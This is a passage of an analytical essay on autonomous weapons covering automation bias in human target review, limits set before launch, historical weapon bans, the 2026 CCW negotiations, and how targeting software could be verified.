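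The highest tempo reported since then was in the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026. Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, told AFP that the Americans had engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day. At that rate, reviewing each target for five minutes would take only 11 people working eight-hour shifts, and reviewing each for an hour would take 125. If the software proposed ten targets for every one the Americans attacked, reviewing every proposal for five minutes would still take only about 105 people.

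Rickli's figure does not show how many targets came from software, or how long anyone spent on them. Accounts also differ on whether the weapons were autonomous. AFP reported that analysts had noted the use of autonomous weapons in American attacks on Iran, but a Pentagon official had told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. The analysts may have been using a broader definition, and neither claim is detailed enough to check.

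More time helps reviewers only if they have evidence to check. A reviewer who sees only the software's conclusion and a confidence score can do little with an extra five minutes. To judge independently, she needs the underlying images or intercepts, and someone to ask when these are unclear. That takes more people than calculated above, but a large military could find them. Delay is a harder problem, because a target may move or hide while she works.

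### Deferring to the machine

Even with enough time, people may accept bad advice from a computer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues tested it on 80 students who monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to report an event. These students noticed only 59 percent of the events the aid missed, although their instruments showed them correctly. Students without the aid noticed 97 percent of the same events.

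A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a task closer to targeting. More than 500 participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how a particular image had been marked and decide whether to attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50, which is no better than guessing. But the task was unusually difficult, the participants were not soldiers, and they had no way to learn that the advice was random.

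Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, also published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers than no course. But the participants were members of the public, and officers who review targets every day might behave differently.

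Deferring to the software can be rational. If the software is right 90 percent of the time and the reviewer is right 70 percent of the time, she will do better by always following it than by always trusting herself. Her review adds something only if she can recognise some of the software's errors. If she can't, her approval gives a false impression of a second check.

When reviewers approve 99 percent of proposed targets, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be looking, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which. An army could find out by secretly adding known false targets to the list and counting how many its reviewers reject. Some airports test security staff this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. A government that did the same and let outsiders see the results would have much better evidence of human control than an assurance that a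 person is in the loop.

### Limits set before launch

Some defenders of autonomous weapons think it is a mistake to look for human control at the moment of attack. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that keeping a person in the loop sometimes works less well than leaving them out, for example when a ship has to defend itself at superhuman speed. Another, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, points to people who act earlier, such as a weapon's designers and the planner who authorises its use in remote areas. On this view, people can control a weapon by limiting what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times.

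A simple calculation suggests that limiting the area a weapon searches could greatly reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose a drone hunts military trucks in an area with two civilian trucks per square kilometre, and has a 1 percent chance of mistaking each civilian truck for a target. If it searches 25 square kilometres, it will encounter 50 civilian trucks, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. If the commander restricts it to four square kilometres, it will encounter eight, and the chance falls to about 8 percent. A reviewer who caught half of the mistakes over the larger area would protect civilians less, reducing the chance only to about 22 percent.

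Limiting a weapon to one attack does not make the first mistake less likely, but it prevents a second. Limiting its flight time gives a family less time to drive into an area that was empty at launch. Restricting the types of target may matter most, because few civilian objects send out signals like those of an air-defence radar, whereas a farmer with a shovel may look much like a soldier with a rifle.

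The ICRC found that armies already use limits of this kind, but the limits are only as reliable as the weapon that applies them. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were so broad that a British jet met them. A drone that loses satellite navigation may leave its permitted area without detecting the error. A rule against using such drones in cities would have prevented the deaths at Zaporizhzhia, but tighter limits on targets would not have, because the drone hit a building on its way to the target.

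Control before launch also depends heavily on testing, since nobody can correct the weapon afterwards. The US Senate's draft would require tests in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and a register of failures and near misses. But the administration has asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee this testing, the Arms Control Association reported.

Limits set before launch can provide real control over a ship's gun, or over a drone that hunts radars in an empty desert. They are much less convincing for a weapon that searches for people in a populated area, because the commander cannot know who will be there and the sensors cannot reliably tell who is a fighter. A state that accepted the limits could still weaken them gradually, by extending the area a little or adding another type of target after each successful mission.

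### Whether machines would spare more civilians

Some argue that human control itself endangers civilians. Gordon Johnson, of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, made this argument in 2005, saying that machines are "not afraid", "don't forget their orders" and would do a better job than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued similarly that a robot can hold fire until it is sure, because it does not have to protect itself. The *Warfare* entry adds that machines might conceal less, citing research in which up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade for harming an innocent person.

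The Vincennes is some evidence for this view. Its combat system recorded that the airliner was climbing, while frightened sailors reported that it was diving towards them. A machine that acted on its own data might not have fired. The Patriot shootings are evidence against the view, because the machine made the first mistake and people went along with that mistake. The Arms Control Association describes an experiment in which image-recognition software repeatedly identified a turtle as a rifle. A tired soldier would be unlikely to make that mistake, so even a machine that made fewer errors overall might attack people whom a human would spare.

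No public study has compared soldiers and autonomous weapons on the same targets in combat. A fair comparison would have to include remote pilots. They are usually in less immediate danger than a soldier face to face with an enemy, so distance already removes some of the fear Arkin wanted to remove. The survey of soldiers and Marines supports recording what weapons do, which an army can do while people still choose the targets.

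Fewer mistakes per attack would not necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths either. If soldiers hit the wrong target in 5 percent of 100 attacks, they make five mistakes. If machines do so in 2 percent of attacks, but are so cheap and quick that the army carries out 500, they make ten.

An army that mainly wanted to protect civilians could require a person and a machine to agree before any attack. If one wrongly approved 5 percent of innocent targets and the other 2 percent, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one innocent target in 1,000 would pass both checks. In practice their mistakes would overlap, especially if the person saw the machine's answer first, so she would have to judge before seeing it. The army would also miss more genuine targets. It would need as many reviewers as before, which would remove much of the time and staff savings that make autonomy attractive.

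## What happened when earlier weapons were restricted

The philosopher Ryan Jenkins thinks states find a weapon much harder to give up once it has proved useful in battle. In his view, activists were racing to ban autonomous weapons before that happened, and have "basically lost that race". He told the Los Angeles Times that the "Rubicon moment" was Ukraine's reported trial of autonomous quadcopters against Russian soldiers.

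Bans that came before a weapon's first use have not consistently lasted better than bans that came after it, as we would expect if first use were the turning point.

| Restriction | Had armies already used the weapon? | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|
| Shells that spread poison gas, 1899 | No | No, it failed in the First World War |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No | Yes, so far |
| Poison gas, 1925 | Yes, on a huge scale | Mostly, with serious breaches |
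| Submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning, 1930 and 1936 | Yes | No, it collapsed early in the Second World War |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Yes | Mostly, but five states left in 2025–2026 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Yes | Mostly among members, but one left in 2025 |

Earlier use of a weapon clearly does not decide whether a restriction succeeds. But Jenkins was talking about weapons that have proved useful, and an army can use a weapon for years and still be disappointed by it.

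### Gas and submarines

In 1899 states banned shells that spread poison gas, which no army had yet used in battle, but did not mention other ways of releasing it. On April 22, 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a history of past attempts to restrict weapons, report that the gas injured or killed 6,000 soldiers. Germany claimed that the attack was legal because a canister is not a shell. Britain and France responded with gas of their own, and both sides were soon firing it in shells despite the ban.

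By the end of the First World War, armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Yet gas had killed only about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, because it caused few deaths among troops with protective gear. When states banned its use again in 1925, they knew from experience how well it worked. All the major powers had gas in the Second World War, but they hardly used it on the battlefield because each expected the enemy to retaliate with gas and neither side to gain much. Restraint was weaker where the victims could not retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Syria's government has used it against its own people. States did not ban possession until 1993, and they destroyed the last declared stocks only in 2023.

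Gas is a poor counterexample to Jenkins's argument, because fighting with it had shown that it was less useful than it first seemed. But it also shows that experience can lower a weapon's value as well as raise it, which he leaves out. The Ukrainian trial he cites hardly proves a great advantage.

Submarines had proved effective, and the attempt to restrict their use failed completely. Under maritime law, a warship had to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine had no room for another crew, and on the surface it was so fragile that a merchant ship could sink it by ramming. Germany mostly obeyed the rule at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, so a submarine that surfaced to give a warning risked destruction. By 1917 Germany was sinking ships on sight.

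States nevertheless wrote the old rule into new treaties in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to follow it, but within weeks Germany began making exceptions. The United States had protested strongly against German submarine attacks in the First World War, but hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor it ordered its fleet to wage unrestricted submarine warfare.

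The rule failed because obeying it took away the submarine's one real advantage, its ability to hide. A rule requiring a person to approve every attack could fail in the same way if jamming cut all the links between drones and their operators. But unlike a submarine captain, an army can obey such a rule and still fight effectively as long as cables and satellite links work.

Japan is perhaps the best counterexample to Jenkins. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns during the invasion of Korea in 1592, so the Japanese knew that guns worked. From 1607 the new Tokugawa government moved the gunsmiths to one city and required its approval for every order. It later paid them salaries whether they made guns or not. Output fell to a few hundred guns a year at most, in a country with half a million samurai. Some historians think this story is exaggerated, because farmers kept guns for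 hunting, but Japan's army largely did without modern firearms for about 250 years, until American warships arrived in 1853. Japan could give up a useful weapon because one government controlled production and no foreign rival was threatening it, and neither is true for the states that might buy autonomous weapons today.

### Mines, and the states that took them back

Anti-personnel mines are a closer test, because armies valued them and many states gave them up anyway. States first tried to regulate their use through a 1980 protocol to the CCW, which required armies to protect civilians from mines, for example by fencing or marking minefields. Many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were, by one estimate, more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. In 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines in all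 circumstances.

By 2022, 164 states had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million antipersonnel mines. More than 50 countries once produced these mines, but the Landmine Monitor, the annual survey of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, now counts only about a dozen. By the early 2010s it could confirm new use by only a handful of governments. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013, although several wars also ended in that period. Casualties have since risen again. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

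On March 18, 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland, which has NATO's longest border with Russia, announced two weeks later that it would leave too. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20, 2026. All five countries said they would still follow the laws of war and protect civilians.

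A state has to give six months' notice to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. That clause was supposed to stop governments from leaving when they were most tempted to, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave early. Ukraine was already at war, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

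The five states that had left the mine ban treaty by February 2026 were only about 3 percent of its members, but all five border Russia. Of the other three members with a land border with Russia, Ukraine had declared that it was suspending the treaty, Norway had chosen to stay, and Belarus is Russia's ally. The ban therefore held much better among states that did not expect to need mines than among those that did. Scharre and Lamberth had anticipated this in 2022, when they wrote that many governments may have felt, in the calm after the Cold War, that they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway.

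A ban can therefore be reversed too, but the Ottawa Treaty made reversal slow. Finland destroyed more than a million mines after joining in 2012 and now has to make or buy new ones. A state that left a ban on autonomous weapons might only have to reload software onto drones it already owned.

The treaty on cluster munitions has had a similar history with weaker support. These weapons are bombs and shells that scatter smaller bomblets. Often 5 to 15 percent of the bomblets fail to explode, and they can kill people years later. In Kosovo, American and British aircraft reportedly dropped 2,000 cluster bombs containing 380,000 bomblets. Even a 5 percent failure rate would have left 19,000 unexploded bomblets on the ground. In 2008, 94 states signed the treaty, which bans the weapons, and as of 2022 no member had used them. Non-members, including Russia and Ukraine, have continued to use them,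 and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. On March 6, 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the treaty.

The cluster munitions ban also exempts some weapons that find their own targets. It permits a weapon with fewer than ten bomblets if, among other conditions, each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms and can "detect and engage a single target object". Australia wanted to keep an artillery shell of this kind, which releases two anti-tank bomblets. Each bomblet uses sensors to find a vehicle, so it would probably count as autonomous under the ICRC's definition. The negotiators treated self-targeting as a way to make a weapon safer for civilians, and defenders of autonomous weapons still make that argument.

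The cases support Jenkins's general point. States have rarely given up a weapon they thought they would soon need, and some have returned to one they had given up. But the cases don't support his conclusion that the race is lost, because more than 150 states still do without anti-personnel mines, even though armies had demonstrated their usefulness for decades.

### What makes restraint last

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a restriction's success depends on how much states want it and how workable it is. How much states want it depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible it seems, for example because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately or makes a crisis more dangerous. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but states that have them keep them because no other weapon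 serves the same purpose.

A restriction is workable only if the rule is clear, armed forces can obey it, and states have some way to check on one another. It also helps if few states have to agree. Rules that an accident can break are especially fragile. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to avoid bombing each other's civilians. On August 24, 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Software that misidentified a civilian as a soldier could end an agreement about autonomous weapons in the same way.

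In wartime, the fear of retaliation matters more than the law. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too, and he concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Written treaties help mainly by making clear what each side expects. Even without any agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying neutron bombs, which kill people but leave most buildings standing.

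Complete bans have also lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, as the two attempts to restrict mines show. A ban can still have exceptions, but they work best when written into the definition of the weapon. Under the Ottawa Treaty, states agree "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, but the treaty defines these so that mines against vehicles remain legal.

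The two researchers list 44 attempts at restriction in their 2022 study and rate only six as outright failures. They still call arms control the exception, and the list doesn't show that it usually works. It leaves out weapons that nobody tried to restrict, and it includes bans on putting weapons on the moon and nuclear weapons on the seabed, which few generals wanted to do. Some ratings are also generous. The researchers rate both the mine and cluster munitions treaties as "generally successful, with some exceptions", although they describe the cluster munitions treaty as less successful in the text.

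A bigger problem is that Scharre and Lamberth do not score every case on every factor, so nobody can check how often a given factor, such as the number of states, made the difference. Once states have given up a weapon, it is also easy to decide that it can't have been very valuable. Their factors suggest good questions to ask about a proposed ban, but cannot be used to estimate the odds that it will succeed.

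### AI on eight dimensions

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, is much more pessimistic. It compares AI with nuclear weapons and with chemical and biological weapons, and finds AI harder to control on all eight of these dimensions:

- its strategic value
- whether its civilian and military uses can be separated
- whether states can verify compliance
- what developing it costs a state's reputation
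- how hard it is to enter the field
- whether there are substitutes
- how much time there is to reach agreement
- whether economic and military motives reinforce each other

Dasdan's result says little about autonomous weapons, strong as it looks, because it concerns AI that approaches or exceeds human intelligence. Dasdan argues that no state could give up such AI without ruining its economy. A rule that lets a drone attack whatever it finds has no civilian value, so a state could ban it and keep its self-driving cars. Armies can also use drones guided by a person instead, and the heads of the UN and the Red Cross are trying to stigmatize machines that target people. However, limits on autonomous weapons are about as hard to verify, and new developers can enter the field about as easily, as Dasdan says is the case for AI.

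The eight dimensions also overlap. Dasdan rates AI badly on both strategic value and the last dimension for the same reason, that AI has both military and economic value. A third dimension, the difficulty of separating civilian from military uses, is closely related. Merging these three would leave six dimensions and give a less dramatic result from the same facts.

Comparing only past successes cannot show which dimensions matter, because there are no failures to set against them. Mines, for instance, are cheap and easy to make, which should have made them hard to ban, but most states banned them. Dasdan supports each rating with only a few lines and is not consistent about what counts as a success. He counts biological weapons as a success in the comparison, but later writes that verification failures have made the treaty against them "largely ineffective".

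Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as confirmation. Despite years of international talks, both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years. Dasdan argues that if states could not control piloted drones, they will certainly fail to control autonomous ones. But no treaty banned piloted drones, so the war does not show that a ban failed. It is good evidence that countries fighting for survival will adopt any useful weapon they are free to use, which is closer to Jenkins's claim than to Dasdan's.

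### Are blinding lasers a good precedent?

Campaigners' favourite precedent is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, because states agreed to it before anyone had used the weapon in war. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper written with a Harvard law clinic, urged the members of the CCW to do the same for autonomous weapons.

The paper recounts that experts at ICRC meetings in 1990 and 1991 predicted that the spread of blinding lasers would be "inevitable" if states allowed them to be developed. The ICRC later warned that such a laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and was about to go into large-scale production. People now give the same reasons for thinking that autonomous weapons can't be stopped. In the 1990s these reasons helped the ban, because they suggested that rich countries would lose their lead within 20 or 30 years and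 would be safer if nobody had the weapon.

Legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied the same month in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She combined her own study of past bans with one by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. She found that only one of them, an active public campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons were already in use, uniquely effective in some situations and potentially disruptive, and nobody could say exactly which ones a ban would cover or how to detect a breach.

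The laser ban, by contrast, required states to give up very little. They can still use lasers for aiming, even if the lasers accidentally blind somebody, and they can use "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily. Crootof thought autonomous weapons had more in common with submarines and with crossbows, which two popes banned in the Middle Ages without effect.

Human Rights Watch (2016) accepted that the two kinds of weapon differ, but argued that the revolutionary nature of autonomous weapons made a ban more urgent. That is a reason to want a ban, but it doesn't answer Crootof's question of whether states would agree to one and keep it. The organisation's stronger reply was that opponents had often called bans on mines and cluster munitions impossible too, yet states adopted both, even though these weapons were already in many arsenals.

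The same 2016 report warned that states would be reluctant to give up autonomous weapons once they had adopted them, especially if their competitors had them too. The warning was meant as a reason to act quickly, but it now weakens the laser precedent, since Russia appears to have used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and navies have had automatic guns for decades. The comparison still holds for types of autonomous weapons that armies have not yet widely adopted.

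Crootof's tally has weaknesses too. She did not weight her conditions, and she judged autonomous weapons as a single group, so a ban on only some of them might do better. She thought states might regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not ban them, as they had with nuclear weapons, and proposed a general treaty with separate protocols for particular issues.

### Three possible bans

A ban on all autonomous weapons would do badly on nearly every factor. Navies would have to give up their automatic anti-missile guns, which human operators cannot replace. Few people are horrified when a machine shoots down a missile. States would also have to agree on how to distinguish autonomous weapons from homing missiles, which is difficult under the Pentagon's own rules, and dozens of them would have to accept the ban. Jenkins is right about a ban this broad, but the campaigners of 2015 had already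 excluded defensive guns from their proposal.

A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people has much better prospects. There is little evidence that these weapons are more useful than piloted drones, and the idea of a machine hunting people disturbs many who would accept an automatic gun on a ship. The rule "no machine may choose a person as its target" is also about as simple as "no gas". The Ottawa Treaty already makes a similar distinction for mines, banning those set off by a person and allowing those set off by a vehicle.

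Drones allowed to attack vehicles would still kill the soldiers riding in them. They might also hit a group of soldiers by mistake, and the other side might take this for a deliberate breach. The negotiators of the laser ban dealt with a similar problem by banning only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. In the same way, a ban on software designed to recognise and attack people would not make every accident a violation.

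The main weakness of a ban on autonomous attacks against people is verification, since an army could add "person" to a drone's list of targets after the inspectors had left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning all small armed drones, whatever their software, because other countries can see a drone's size. Some Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile for the same reason, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. But armies that now buy piloted drones by the million are unlikely to accept a ban on all small armed drones. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would probably have to rely on evidence from captured drones and the fear of retaliation. As with the Ottawa Treaty, most states might join while the largest powers stayed out, and some members might leave when a neighbour threatened them.

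Armies would give up the least by accepting a ban on **weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict**, because commanders have little use for weapons that might hit their own troops. But this ban would be the hardest of the three to define. If a drone attacks the wrong object on one flight in 100, governments will disagree about whether it is predictable, because they know the error rate but not which flight will go wrong. In 2022 China proposed a definition of unacceptable weapons so narrow that a state accepting it would give up almost nothing. States would also have to share test results to prove compliance, and an enemy could learn from those results when the weapon fails. Such a ban could still be worth having if it stopped armies from fielding weapons they had barely tested, but on its own it would permit a well-tested drone that finds and attacks people.

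## Whether a treaty can still set limits

Russia, the United States, China, Israel and Ukraine all belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which makes it the natural place to agree on a ban. The CCW contains mostly general rules, while the limits on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, are in separate protocols that bind only the states that accept them. Russia could therefore let the other members adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and then refuse to join, but so far it has tried to stop them from negotiating one.

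### How one state can block a decision

CCW members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block even a very popular proposal. If each of the 128 members had only a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that none would object would be 0.99^128, or about 28 percent. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can decide by a two-thirds majority, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out.

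A state that does not intend to join a protocol still has reasons to block it. Once the protocol exists, other governments can criticise the state for ignoring it, allies that have joined may refuse to take part in some operations, and its arms companies may lose customers.

Deciding by consensus also has an advantage. Some major powers probably take part in the expert talks because nobody can outvote them, and SIPRI describes the talks as one of the few places where major powers still discuss arms control.

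### From informal meetings to an agreed text

CCW members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to agree on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its text on September 4, 2026.

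Meanwhile, the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In 2025, 156 states voted in its disarmament committee to ask the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement carried by A News. No single state can block such resolutions, but they are not binding.

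UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric asked in 2023 for specific bans and restrictions by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, saying that the risks had grown and that many of the engineers who develop such systems had warned of the dangers, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

The experts' text starts by describing which weapons it covers. In the chair's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), these were weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record on the day the group adopted the final version that coverage depends on a weapon's capability, not its intended purpose. By this reading, a sentry gun with an automatic mode is covered even if its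 crew usually approves each shot. In den Bosch also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have picked out and a class of objects from which the weapon selects a target. The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

A test of capability is easier to apply to a captured weapon than a test of intent. But the capability test covers many weapons that armies use under close human control, so it is better suited to deciding which weapons to regulate than which to ban.

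The text also requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that armies obey the law, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. In March the American delegation had reportedly opposed the phrase "human control" and preferred to speak of judgment. In the final wording, "human" modifies only "judgment".

The ICRC had welcomed the chair's draft in August, writing in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it captured much of the group's discussion, but the final version was weaker. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Brazil complained that the text no longer mentioned the need for autonomous weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable, and that it left out the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit (*Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic UN transcript). Austria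 told the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those that weakened the text.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans both autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people directly. The treaty would let states keep other autonomous weapons but would limit their targets, where and for how long they operate, and how many attacks they make.

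The experts' text restricts weapons that cannot comply with existing law, whereas the ICRC would also ban some that can. Suppose a drone searches an empty stretch of front line, correctly recognises an enemy soldier in a trench and kills him. The law of war normally allows an army to kill enemy soldiers unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so the attack could be legal today. The ICRC would prohibit it because a machine chose a person as its target. The ICRC could accept an attack on an empty tank if the drone's user kept within the other limits.

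This is a disagreement about what the law should be, so better drafting will not settle it. A government that thinks the attack on the soldier is acceptable has no reason to sign the second ban.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from November 16 to 20 and had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to the Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Campaigners wanted the members to finish a protocol within a year, as Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups had urged beforehand.

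Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing the Guardian, listed Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine's position is notable because the country is at war and would have more immediate reason than most to want the weapons.

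Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some of its formal meetings. Negotiators then argued for hours over a few words and finished after four in the morning on November 21. They gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal force. The instrument could become a binding protocol, but nobody has promised that it will.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. She also regretted that arguments over procedure had left no time to review whether states were obeying the CCW's existing rules. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark, who helped organise the 2015 letter, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.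 One diplomat whose country wanted new laws told Reuters the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, because the experts now have to produce an instrument and address its legal force. But a state that objected in 2026 can object again to the text, to a recommendation that it be binding, and to its adoption. Nothing Russia or the United States said in 2026 suggests they will change their minds by 2028. The Ukrainian drone developer Walrus expected autonomous weapons to become more common within 18 months, before the new mandate ends.

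Support for negotiations has grown quickly, however. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. A year later, 76 did, including 70 CCW members, or about 55 percent of the membership. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 would be enough if they all agreed. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the way states adopted the CCW itself, by consensus. The majority could therefore start negotiations over Russia's objection but probably could not finish them.

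### The case that existing law is enough

Russia made the clearest case against new rules at the September meeting. Its delegate said the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans. He added that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons, and that each state should decide how people control them.

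Other states had narrower objections. India said the technology was changing quickly, that states face different threats, and that any rules should avoid stigmatising new technologies. Turkey insisted that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding treaty and that "control and human judgment" does not mean constant direct control. Singapore wanted binding rules eventually, but thought a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

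The American delegation said the experts needed several more years, more sessions each year and probably subgroups on particular legal and technical problems. It proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to their own weapons.

Under existing law, an army may not deliberately attack civilians or use a weapon that cannot be aimed at a military target, and it must take care to avoid harming civilians. These rules apply whether or not a machine does the aiming. A government willing to break them would probably break a new rule too.

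But the existing rules leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. If a drone attacks the wrong object on one flight in 100, one army's lawyers could approve it for use near a village while another's rejected it, and neither army would have to publish its reasons. Austria warned of such a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The American statement also weakens the claim that existing law is enough. Among the questions the experts had not settled, it listed how that law applies to autonomous weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. If states still cannot agree on those questions after more than a decade, existing law is not clear enough to guide the people who build and use the weapons.

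Russia's proposal to let each state decide the form of human control would also prevent other states from checking whether Russia was following the rule, because Russia would have chosen the rule's content itself.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Rivals are unlikely to keep an agreement if a breach can stay hidden for years, so verification matters. Cold War inspectors could often measure what they needed to know. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. They looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted.

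To tell whether a drone can attack people without an operator's approval, an inspector first has to find out which program is on it. The owner could give her a copy of the approved program, and she could compare the two using a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes the program, the code changes too. But she would have to read the drone's memory with her own equipment, because the owner could program the drone to report the expected code.

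She then has to find out what the program does. A list of target categories may be readable, as it reportedly was in the drone from Zaporizhzhia. But the recognition software consists of millions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from reading them how it will react to every picture. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for interpreting such software are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. She could show the drone thousands of pictures of people and watch its response, but it might still react to a picture she had not tried.

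Finally, an inspector has to know that the weapon will still run the same program after she leaves. A soldier can load a different one in minutes, whereas replacing a banned missile takes a factory and months of work.

All of this is harder because states have reason to keep their targeting software secret. An enemy who can study the software can work out how to fool it. Turkey said that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

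### What inspectors could check instead

Attack logs are the best-known alternative. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep tamper-proof records showing that a person had ordered each attack. Each record would include what the operator saw, what she ordered and when. The state would keep the record secret but deposit its hash with an international body. If another state disputed the attack, the first state would hand over the record so that inspectors could check that it still matched the hash.

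The hashes would take up almost no space. At 32 bytes each, hashes for 8,200 attacks a day, roughly the number of FPV drones Ukraine planned to make each day, would total about a quarter of a megabyte. The state could send them in batches so that an enemy could not use their timing to follow the fighting.

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that the record was true to begin with. An army could have a program press the button and record it as a human decision. It could also leave an attack out of the log entirely, and others would notice the gap only if they could prove whose drone it was. Logs would still be useful against careless approval. If they showed that an operator had looked at each target for two seconds, it would be hard to claim she had exercised much judgment.

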